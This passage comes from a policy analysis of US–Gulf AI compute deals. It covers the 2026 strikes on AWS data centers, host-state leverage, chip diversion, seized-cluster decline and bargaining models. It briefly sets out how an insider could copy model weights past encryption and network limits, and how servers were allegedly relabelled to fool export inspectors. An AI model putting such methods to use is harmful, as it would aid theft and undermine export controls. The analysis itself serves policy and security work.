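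Arbitration is therefore most useful as a deterrent, before anyone cuts the power. A government that expects to pay billions in compensation, and higher interest on its loans afterwards, has a reason to choose a milder measure. But a tenant that needs its computing back within a week can't wait for a ruling, so it has to negotiate or move elsewhere.

### What tenants lost in the strikes of March 2026

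No host government is known to have shut down a large foreign AI cluster to pressure its partner. The best evidence of what tenants would lose comes from Iranian attacks on ordinary cloud data centers. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the US and Israel, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE, and another drone came down near a third site in Bahrain.

AWS first said only that "objects" had hit a UAE data center, causing sparks and fire. It confirmed the drone strikes on 2 March, nearly 36 hours after first reporting problems, according to The Stack. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage (Fortune (2026)).

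Local authorities cut the power to one AWS site in the UAE to contain a fire, according to The Network DNA (2026), a technology blog. AWS then had to wait for permission to restore it, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. The authorities had a good reason, but a hostile host state could also declare a site unsafe and cut its power, and the operator could not simply switch it back on.

AWS divides each of its data center regions into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centers and is supposed to fail independently of the others, so a customer that spreads its work across zones should survive the loss of one. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage went beyond what its services "are designed to withstand".

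In the UAE, AWS still listed 37 services as disrupted at the end of April and had suspended billing (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next Bahrain update in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

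Most customers had moved their systems in time. In March, AWS had advised them to restore from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. In Bahrain, most moved during the month or so between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the second, according to a Reuters report published by The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The customers that permanently lost data had kept their only copy at the damaged sites.

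Some tenants cannot move so easily, because banks may need a regulator's approval to take data abroad and governments rarely keep their own data in another country. Estonia is an exception. Since 2019 it has kept copies of its main databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. EnterpriseAM found no Gulf state with such an arrangement.

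An AI developer can copy a model's weights to another continent in advance, but the copy is useless without enough chips to run it. A tenant that lost 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would have to find about 100,000 free GB300s elsewhere, and cloud companies seldom keep that many idle.

Cutting the power would do much less lasting damage than a drone strike, because the machines and data would survive. The host could reopen the site after a week if it got what it wanted, which makes a short shutdown a more believable threat than destruction. But many tenants would then copy their data and move their most important work abroad in case the host did it again.

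#### What Iran claims

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". AWS confirmed the physical damage, but not the site's military role or that the drone was aimed at it. After Iranian missiles hit Bahrain again in July, Iranian state media claimed the data center there had been "destroyed". AWS said in September only that it could not restore access, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

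Iranian commentators have also argued that a data center serving both the economy and military aims loses its legal immunity as a civilian site (Mehr News Agency, *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, "The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure"). The laws of war do allow attacks on some objects with military uses, but the presence of an American cloud company doesn't by itself make a site a lawful target. The attacker has to show that the particular site makes an effective contribution to military action and that the expected civilian harm isn't excessive.

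### How the war changes the returns

Speed was the UAE's main advantage before the war. It took an average of about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center there, compared with about two years in the US, according to a model of data center economics by two of the authors of Just Security's July article. They then changed three assumptions to reflect the war:

- construction takes six months longer;
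- construction costs rise by 10%, leaving out the computing equipment;
- war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital investment each year.

With these changes, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the US. The article does not give the size of the gap, and a data center with lower returns could still make a profit.

The six-month delay alone turns the UAE's two-month lead into a four-month disadvantage. If the investor has already bought the chips, storing them for that time also uses up 10–17% of their three-to-five-year life. The insurance looks cheaper, at $50 million a year for a $10 billion data center, but that assumes a premium of 0.5%, which may be too low for a site that Iran has named as a target. Insurance money also would not give tenants their computing back.

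The paper calls its assumptions relatively conservative, and what has happened since partly supports them. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some supplies. However, work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages (EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026)). Abu Dhabi may also accept a lower return than a private investor would, because it wants the campus partly for political reasons.

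Better protection would add to these costs. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5–20 million per site, and advanced security can account for up to 5% of construction costs, according to consultants cited by EnterpriseAM. UAE officials are also considering underground and blast-resistant buildings. Brookings doubts that even hardened sites and air defences would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks, or protect the power lines that data centers need.

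### Who defends the data center

The UAE can't defend the Abu Dhabi campus on its own against Iran, which is close enough to reach it with drones. It relies on the US for much of its air defence equipment and for the military threat that might deter an attack. If the Emirati government seized American computing hardware, it would put that protection at risk.

The US depends on the host in more practical ways. Emirati forces control the airspace, Emirati police and firefighters reach the site first, and Emirati officials decide when it is safe to reconnect the power. Many investment treaties promise "full protection and security", but tribunals usually read this as a duty of reasonable care rather than a guarantee. If a host moved its air defences from a foreign data center to an airport, an investor would find it very hard to prove that it did so to apply pressure.

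Iran has tried to use this dependence by threatening the hosts. In late March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as possible targets, including G42 and several US technology giants. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned Gulf governments to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. Hosts supply the land and energy in a compute deal, so Iran is trying to get them to carry out the cutoff themselves.

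Analysts disagree about whether data centers will make the US more willing to defend the Gulf. CSIS argued before the strikes that computing would tie Washington to the region much as oil once did, and Brookings thinks a concentration of AI training sites there could lead to new US defence commitments. But Just Security points out that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh came under attack because of a war the US had helped to start. So far, too little American computing has been at risk to test either view. The US would lose far more from an attack on a finished 5-gigawatt campus than it lost in March, and it also has many other reasons to defend the Gulf.

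## What seized or diverted chips would be worth

A host could get more out of a cluster than its deal allows by taking over the whole site, moving chips elsewhere, renting computing time to a forbidden user, or copying the weights of the AI models that tenants run there.

| Act | Who would notice | What the host would still need from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the whole site | Everyone, the same day | Parts, repairs and updates, which would stop |
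| Moving chips elsewhere | Inspectors or location checks, if they work | Little at first; parts and repairs later, from unofficial sources |
| Renting time to a forbidden user | The cloud operator, if it looks closely | Normal support, which would continue |
| Copying model weights | Possibly nobody | Nothing, apart from chips to run the model |

### Moving chips, renting them out and copying models

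Some chips are much easier to move than others. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal. The GB300s planned for Abu Dhabi usually come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne. A thief would need trucks to move the racks and another building with the right cooling to run them.

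US prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others conspired to route $2.5 billion in servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, and filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers to fool auditors, as Fortune (2026) reported. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, one of the defendants and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial numbers and reattach them, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can miss thousands of diverted servers.

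Renting out computing time doesn't require moving any chips. Whoever holds the administrator accounts can do it most easily, so the UAE would have a better chance on G42's own machines than on those run by OpenAI and Oracle. A forbidden customer could also rent through a shell company without the operator's knowledge. Even a small share of a large cluster would be valuable. By Epoch AI's figures, a tenth of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would equal about a fifth of Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China.

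Model weights are the easiest of these assets to carry. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper by Meta engineers (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), mentions a model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights). At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Developers can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and an insider with the right account could copy them at that point. Recent Nvidia chips can shield a running model from the server's administrator, though this protection is weaker against someone who can take the hardware to a laboratory. A host government has that physical access, and it can also pressure local staff. The developer can limit how fast data leaves the site over the network. At 100 megabits per second, two terabytes would take almost two days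 to copy, which gives the developer's security team some time to notice, but the limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

A stolen model loses its value quickly as open-weight models improve. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. A host that copied a newly released model would gain about half a year over someone who waited for an open-weight equivalent, at least in that field. An unreleased model would be worth more. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer couldn't switch off the copy.

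### Why a host might prefer quiet diversion

According to Just Security, the Gulf states could try to seize the chips if Washington broke the deal or if AI became so important that they wanted more control. They could also freeze payments or return to Chinese suppliers.

A host that seized a site would gain everything on it once but forgo later deliveries. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about as many chips as G42's reported share of one year's deliveries. If that share stayed the same, the host would forgo about as many chips within a year as it had seized, and the forgone chips would be newer.

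If the host diverts chips quietly, deliveries and repairs can continue. The host can stop when inspections become stricter, and it can blame a reseller or a dishonest employee if Washington finds out. Suppose discovery would cause the host a loss *L*, and the chance of discovery in a given year is *p*. Diversion is worthwhile if its yearly gain is greater than *p* × *L*. Everyone sees a seizure, so its gain has to be greater than *L*. If *p* is 5%, a year of diversion needs to gain the host only a twentieth as much as a seizure to be worth the risk.

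Nobody knows *p*, the annual chance of discovery, but it probably rises with the size of the diversion. A host could hide a few thousand chips' worth of computing among ordinary jobs, but it couldn't hide a training run that took half the cluster away from paying tenants. The risk also grows over time. If *p* is 5%, the chance of discovery within five years is about 23%, and a scheme that lasts that long involves many people who could reveal it.

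### What still works after a seizure

A seized cluster would still have its chips, installed drivers and power supply. The host could replace the foreign company's cloud software with open-source programs for scheduling jobs and training models, and run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. It would need engineers who can set this up on tens of thousands of chips, and many such engineers in the UAE are foreigners who might leave.

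Rebuilding the software would also take time. If the leading clusters grow 2.5 times a year, a four-month rebuild would reduce the host's compute as a share of theirs by about a quarter before the host could run any jobs.

Other parts of the system would slowly deteriorate. Nvidia publishes the source code for part of its driver, but its chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so local engineers couldn't fix firmware faults. They could disconnect the cluster from the internet to make up for missing security updates, which would work for a military user but not for a public chatbot.

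Repairs are harder still. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that over two years of running a cluster called Vela, an average of 2% of the servers crashed each month. IBM's staff could replace faulty memory modules, but the vendor usually had to repair or replace a system with a failed GPU board. IBM kept about 10% of its servers as spares so that training could restart at full size.

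Nvidia says that using restricted chips without its support is a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, and China's repair shops are evidence against the claim. About a dozen small companies there fix banned Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 a month for $1,400 to $2,800 each and has a test room for 256 servers. These shops mostly handle the H100 and the older A100, so a Gulf host couldn't count on them to repair GB300 racks. To use them, the host would also have to let Chinese technicians near the hardware or ship the faulty parts to China.

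### How fast a seized cluster falls behind

A seized cluster declines in two ways: its own chips fail, and clusters elsewhere grow. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year without repair, and that the computing power of the leading clusters multiplies by *g* each year. After *t* years, (1 − *f*)^*t* of the seized computing still runs, while the leaders are *g*^*t* times as large as before. The cluster's standing, compared with 100% on the day of the seizure, is:

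standing after *t* years = ((1 − *f*) / *g*)^*t*

With *f* = 9% and *g* = 2.5, about 83% of the original computing capacity still works after two years, but the cluster's standing has fallen to 13%.

#### How many chips fail

The 9% comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory in 54 days, or about 9% of the chips per year. The data scientist David Bader gives the same rate in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), but his estimate may be based on the same Meta data.

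The 9% figure probably overstates how many chips die, because a GPU that interrupts a job often works again after a restart. Meta's newer data also point to a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with about 30% caused by GPU or memory faults. At eight GPUs per server, those faults come to roughly 3% a year. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* points to an even lower rate in older hardware, the Titan supercomputer, where more than 95% of the best-cooled GPUs survived three years. Those chips used much less power than today's, however.

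A host without a vendor could also do much worse than Meta. If its servers crashed at IBM's rate of 2% a month and it could repair none of them, it would lose more than a fifth of its servers in a year.

#### How fast the leaders grow

The 2.5 figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which studied leading systems from 2019 to early 2025 and gave a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from better ones. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the record for computing power at a single site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, but it had only ten data points, and its simulations ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

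The table shows the position after two years for different values of *f* and *g*.

| Yearly failures (*f*) | Computing still running | Standing if *g* = 2.3 | Standing if *g* = 2.5 | Standing if *g* = 3.3 | Standing if *g* = 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 9% | 83% | 16% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 64% | 12% | 10% | 6% | 2% |

Growth in compute elsewhere would reduce the cluster's standing far more than chip failures would. Even if the host's technicians repaired every failure, the cluster's standing would fall to 16% of its initial level after two years at *g* = 2.5, so the host would need new chips to keep its place.

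These figures would give the seized cluster's size relative to the world's largest only if the two started out equal. Stargate UAE's first phase would have 250,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's newer site. It would therefore start at 23% of the size of the largest cluster and, with *f* = 9% and *g* = 2.5, fall to about 3% after two years.

The decline would also be less smooth than the formula implies. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then projects one with 3.7 million H100 equivalents for January 2028. A host that seized the first phase in December 2026 would fall only slightly further behind the largest site for most of a year, but by January 2028 it would have about 6% of that site's computing power.

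### Training, everyday use and military use

The first phase would be worth little for training frontier models (the most advanced ones), even on the day it was seized. In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought a Gulf company would need more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents within two years to be on track for a frontier-scale data center. The first phase falls well short of that, and the largest sites have grown a great deal since then.

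Large training runs also depend on engineering that the host might not have. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for useful work. Meta's method raises this to 80% by letting most of the cluster continue while one part recovers. Meta has published the method, but a new team would still have to make it work on a cluster that someone else designed.

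Finding and replacing unreliable servers also cut the failure rate of large jobs on Meta's research clusters from 14% to 4%, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). A host with no supply of new servers could find the bad ones but would have to replace them from its own shrinking stock. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that larger systems need 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures. If the host kept a tenth of its surviving machines in reserve, the 83% still running after two years would leave about 75% of the original machines available for work.

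A full gigawatt of chips would be worth much more. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have the equivalent of 2 million H100s by January 2028, more than half of the largest site's total then. Seizing those chips could give the host a serious chance of training frontier models for perhaps a year, if it had the researchers.

For everyday use, such as answering questions or translating documents, the absolute amount of computing power matters more than the cluster's rank. After two years of unrepaired failures at 9%, the first phase would still have the power of about 207,000 H100s, slightly more than the original Colossus had when it was the world's largest AI cluster in 2025. Fortune (2025) cites analysts at Alpine Macro who say the newest hardware is often not essential for this work, and that better software has made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally.

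Old chips can still become too expensive to run. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), an H100 loses nearly all its value once its power and cooling cost more than its output earns. A state with its own gas plants might keep running the chips anyway, because it wants the services and has no other hardware. But seizing them would gain it only the computing that foreign tenants had been using, since G42 could already use its own share.

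Military users may need even fewer chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think tens of thousands are enough for sophisticated intelligence analysis and for modelling nuclear weapons. They mention El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. If 9% failed each year, the roughly 100,000 GB300s in the first 200 megawatts would take almost nine years to fall to 44,000. The nuclear comparison is weak, though, because Nvidia built the GB300 for low-precision AI work, with little capacity for the high-precision arithmetic that such simulations normally use.

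The GB300 is much better suited to intelligence analysis, image recognition and cyber operations. A few thousand chips could support a useful programme for years, especially with a stolen model, and a host could divert that many without taking over the site. A cluster's declining standing is therefore a good reason to doubt that a host would seize it to win the AI race, but it offers little reassurance about military misuse.

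### Western aircraft in Russia

Russia's seizure of Western aircraft shows how long a country can keep advanced equipment running without the manufacturers' support. After Western governments sanctioned Russia over its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, foreign leasing companies cancelled their contracts and demanded their planes back. Russia restricted aircraft exports and let its airlines put the planes on the Russian register. More than 400 leased planes, worth about $10 billion, were in Russia at the time, and the owners recovered only a small number.

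Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts and technical help. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Russian airlines were taking parts from some planes to keep others flying. A year later, Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines since May 2022 through intermediaries in countries including the UAE, Turkey and China. Aeroflot also sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for maintenance.

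These methods worked better than many people expected. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2024, roughly as many as in 2021. The newest planes caused the most trouble. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets were out of service by late 2024, mainly because of problems with their American engines. The GB300 is more like those engines than like an older, well-understood plane.

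Many owners eventually got money, but the planes stayed in Russia. In September 2023 AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company, received $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 planes and five spare engines that Aeroflot and one of its subsidiaries had leased. Russian state funds paid for many such settlements. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the leasing companies' war-risk insurers also had to pay, and AerCap alone won about $1 billion.

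The comparison overstates how useful seized chips would be to a host that wants to compete in AI. An airliner from 2018 carries as many passengers today as it did when it was new, and rival airlines' planes haven't become several times better. In the formula, *g* is close to 1 for aircraft. Russia could also buy used parts on a large world market, while GB300 racks are new and Nvidia has more control over who gets them.

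In other respects a seized cluster would be easier to run than a seized plane. Engineers can take more risks when repairing GPUs, because a failed GPU usually just interrupts a job, while a bad repair can bring down a plane. Russian airlines couldn't safely fly the disputed planes to many countries, because the owners might have had them seized at the airport, and this gave Russia a reason to pay for them. Chips never have to leave the building, so a Gulf host would have less to fear from foreign courts. Its main reason to settle would be to get the next generation of chips.

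## How dependence is divided and how it shifts over time

A host that wants the next generation of chips has a reason to keep its side of a deal, and so does an exporter whose companies have moved work to the host's data centers. Each side's leverage, or ability to get concessions, depends on which side would lose more if the deal ended. That depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would have without the deal. Scholars have long studied such relationships in trade, finance and mining, and their theories disagree about which side gains more leverage and how long it keeps it.

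### What the theories predict

Any state can interrupt its own trade, which gives it some power over every country that would be hurt by losing that trade. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (Hirschman, 1945) examines when a government can make the most of this power. The same shipment can matter far more to one partner than to the other. If the UAE stopped buying Nvidia's chips, Nvidia could probably sell most of them elsewhere, but the UAE couldn't get comparable chips from a supplier outside US control. By Hirschman's reasoning, Washington has more leverage than the UAE as long as that remains true.

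Economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on recent trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the US has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). This finding covers trade in general, and the US is unusually strong in AI chips. It still matters in the Gulf because China is one of the largest trading partners of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Just Security points out that much of the money the two countries have promised to invest in America comes from selling oil to China. Neither can side completely with Washington on technology without risking some of that income.

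Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), studied relationships in which both sides depend on each other but one depends more. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how much a break hurts before either side can adjust, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts after they have adjusted. In a compute deal, the more sensitive side can be the less vulnerable one. A power cut in Abu Dhabi would hurt US tenants the same day, but they could move their work elsewhere over some months. A ban on new chips would hardly affect the UAE in the first month, but a year later the UAE would still have no equal supplier. US companies are therefore more sensitive and the UAE is more vulnerable, so a long dispute should favour Washington.

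In later work, Keohane and Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that they stay lopsided because companies that want low costs tend to do business through the same few hubs, which then attract still more users. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

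A state needs the right institutions at home to take advantage of a hub. With SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, the US and its allies could both obtain information and cut countries off. On the internet, the US could make its companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut off whole countries. For AI chips, it has had such an institution for years in the export licensing system. Farrell and Newman would expect US control to last, because a rival to Nvidia would need many buyers and programmers to switch at about the same time. Their argument excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Land and electricity are closer to such commodities, since many countries have them, although few can supply gigawatts quickly.

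Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) predicts that leverage will move to the host country. Eden (2000) traces his idea, the "obsolescing bargain", to the natural resource industries. A mining company can choose between countries before it digs a mine, but it can't move the mine afterwards, so the host can then demand higher taxes or a larger share. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls assets in this position "hostages". Companies that expect this ask for higher returns, make shorter commitments or don't invest.

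A compute deal differs from a mining deal in two ways. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, so the host soon has to go back to the same supplier. The Emiratis are also paying for most of the immovable assets in Abu Dhabi, whereas the foreign company pays for them in Vernon's model. A gas plant and cooling system built for a gigawatt of AI chips are worth much less without the chips, so the host's own investment also gives the supplier leverage.

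### An invented deal worth 100

A simple bargaining model can show how these forces combine. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to the exporter and the host together. Each side gets at least its outside option, since it would otherwise walk away, and they split the remaining gain equally:

exporter's share = exporter's outside option + (100 − both outside options) ÷ 2

| Stage | Exporter's outside option | Host's outside option | Gain left to split | Exporter's share | Host's share |
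|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After installation | 10 | 35 | 55 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| When the chips need replacing | 25 | 15 | 60 | 55 | 45 |

Before construction, the exporter can sell its chips to other buyers, and its cloud companies can build in other countries. The host has money and electricity but no other source of the best chips. More buyers competing for chips would improve the exporter's alternatives to a deal, and a second supplier would improve the host's.

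After installation, the exporter can't easily get the chips back, and its companies have customers and data on the site. The host's outside option rises to 35 because it could keep the cluster running for a while without foreign help. The size of the rise depends mostly on local engineers, spare parts and how quickly the installed chips lose value. If the exporter could disable the chips remotely, the host's outside option would hardly rise.

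When the chips need replacing, the exporter can offer the next generation to someone else. Its outside option is 25 instead of 30 because its companies would still lose by leaving the site. The host has ageing chips, but also buildings and a power supply that it didn't have at the start, so its outside option is 15 instead of 10.

The split of the 100 points depends only on the difference between the two outside options. A host gains half a point for each point it adds to its own outside option or takes off the exporter's. It can therefore improve its position by training its own engineers or by persuading US companies to move more of their work to its territory.

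In the model, a deal that would benefit both sides can still fail. Suppose the exporter's outside option before construction were 40. The two sides would agree to give it 65, but the exporter would foresee that the host could reopen the terms after installation and leave it with 37.5, less than the 40 it could get elsewhere. It would turn the deal down, even though the deal is worth 100 and the two outside options add up to only 50. A host that wants the chips therefore has a reason to accept some limits on what it can do after installation.

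In practice, the side that loses less by waiting often gets more than half of the gain, and the exporter here is a government and several companies that want different things. The stages also overlap. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts, so the two sides are still at the first stage for nearly all of the campus. The UAE has much more to lose in future deliveries than it could gain by using its hold over the first phase.

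### How a break affects later deals

Other governments watch how a dispute ends and change their plans. In the invented example, suppose Washington cuts off one host. The next host spends 10 on backup systems, which reduces the value of its deal from 100 to 90. It also starts buying from a second supplier, which raises its outside option from 10 to 20. If a host instead seizes a site, its next partner spends 10 on insurance and guards. Other suppliers refuse to deal with the host, so the host's outside option falls to 0.

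| What happened earlier | Value of the new deal | Exporter's outside option | Host's outside option | Exporter's share | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| The exporter cut off another host | 90 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| The host seized a site | 90 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

With these numbers, the side that caused the earlier break bears the whole loss. But if the cautious host found only a weak second supplier, which raised its outside option to 14, the exporter would lose 7 and the host 3.

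An exporter usually has more deals at stake than a host does. If ten other hosts reacted as in the second row, Washington would lose 10 in each deal, or 100 in total, as much as the entire deal it broke. A cutoff therefore causes large losses unless the other hosts believe that the target deserved it. The June 2026 order to Anthropic did badly by this standard because it cut off friendly countries that had done nothing wrong.

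*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, says the Biden administration's country limits on chips sent a "clear signal" that Washington was willing and able to control access. Egan writes that even close allies were calling for computing that doesn't come from the US. Buying alternatives is much harder than calling for them, though, and most governments that want large AI clusters still order Nvidia's chips.

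### How much US companies depend on the Gulf

American AI companies could lose everything they now have in the Gulf and still keep nearly all of their computing, although the exact share located there is unclear. In Synergy's count of hyperscale data centers, 46% of capacity is outside the US, but the count includes Chinese companies and doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers. The whole Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned, according to figures from the property firm JLL that EnterpriseAM cites. When the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE open, they will have less than a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single site in the US.

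Plans for the next decade are much larger. Saudi Arabia's Humain wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI computing by 2034, which would be 6–7% of the world's AI workload, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Elon Musk has announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain. The firmest recent plan is an October 2026 agreement between Humain and Nvidia to install about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of the year, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Fortune, 2026). The full 84 megawatts would be just over 1% of Humain's goal for 2034.

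US companies want to build in the Gulf mainly because electricity is hard to get at home. Data centers used 4.4% of US power in 2023, and CSIS cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028. Slow permits and crowded grids delay new US sites, while the Gulf states have cheap energy and governments that can approve projects quickly. But wartime delays would more than cancel the UAE's small lead in construction speed. A company that can't wait for a grid connection in Virginia could also look outside the Gulf. Egan recommends Australia and the United Kingdom as partners for frontier AI, partly to get around American bottlenecks.

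Building abroad could also make it harder over time for the US to fall back on data centers at home. If US companies can run their largest projects in the Gulf, they have less reason to lobby for faster permits and more power plants at home. Just Security raised this concern in 2025 and suggested that Washington could make later stages of the Gulf deals depend on equal progress in the US.

The hosts need American companies for customers as well as chips. S&P projects that the electricity load of Saudi data centers will grow by 29% a year from 2024 to 2030, to about 4.6 times its 2024 level. Phenomenal World warns that the losses could be enormous if demand doesn't grow as fast. US cloud companies and AI developers bring customers from around the world, and a host that drove them out would have to find customers for the data centers itself.

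### Gulf money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

American AI companies also need Gulf capital, although the sums in the headlines mix promises with payments.

| Commitment or payment | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati investment in the US over ten years | $1.4 trillion | Pledge |
| Saudi investment in the US | $600 billion to $1 trillion, depending on the account | Pledge |
| Humain's purchases from Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | Plan; US approval for 35,000 |
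| FTX's shares in Anthropic, 2024 | $884 million | Sold, mostly to the UAE |
| OpenAI funding round, October 2024 | $6.6 billion from all investors | Raised; MGX was a main backer |
| Anthropic funding round, September 2025 | $13 billion from all investors | Raised; Qatar's state fund took part |
| xAI funding round, January 2026 | $20 billion from all investors | Raised; MGX and Qatar's fund took part |
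| Anthropic funding round, February 2026 | $30 billion from all investors | Raised; MGX was a co-leader |
| Humain's stake in xAI | $3 billion | Invested before xAI merged with SpaceX |

Most of these figures come from Phenomenal World, and the February 2026 figure is from EnterpriseAM. The four funding rounds raised almost $70 billion, but it is unclear how much of that came from the Gulf. Even if Gulf investors supplied half, their $35 billion would equal only a quarter of what the UAE would have to invest in one year to keep its ten-year pledge. The pledges are therefore a poor measure of how much American AI companies have received. This comparison doesn't show that the UAE is breaking its promise, because the pledge also covers industries other than AI.

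Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October 2026, gives no figures for Gulf ownership because no Gulf investor reached the 5% that would require disclosure. Existing investors expect the company to be worth $1.5–1.75 trillion, so an undisclosed stake just under 5% could be worth more than $70 billion.

Such stakes probably give Gulf governments less leverage than their size suggests. An investor can't demand its money back from a company that has spent it on chips and salaries, and a small shareholder can't set company policy. The shares are also under US jurisdiction, so Washington could freeze them in a serious dispute. The obsolescing bargain therefore applies to Gulf investors in California as well as to American companies in Abu Dhabi. Gulf governments have more leverage with money they haven't yet invested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly been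 trying to raise $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026, and a refusal would matter more to OpenAI than a complaint from an existing shareholder.

AI companies that take Gulf money haven't always supported chip sales to the Gulf. Anthropic publicly backed the Biden administration's limits on chip exports and called for keeping chips in democratic countries. It then accepted investments from Qatar and the UAE's MGX, so it now has more reason to avoid a quarrel with either country.

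### One chip supplier

The Gulf depends on Nvidia for almost all of its access to advanced AI chips. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training AI models. AMD and Qualcomm also make AI chips, but their products need the same US approvals. Buying from all three would give a host some protection against a shortage or price increase at Nvidia, but none against an export ban.

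The risk of relying on one company became clear in November 2026, when Jensen Huang lost his position as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had personally promoted Nvidia's chips to governments and knew Gulf leaders. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that existing partnerships were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, but that they would lose some momentum without him. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary on the Gulf deals, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, check its customers more carefully and announce fewer new deals.

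For Gulf governments, a change in Washington's policy would be worse than a change at Nvidia. The scandal gave members of Congress new arguments for stricter chip laws. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, both called for chip controls that month. Washington's decisions can sharply limit what a buyer receives. On the day Humain announced plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000, about 6%.

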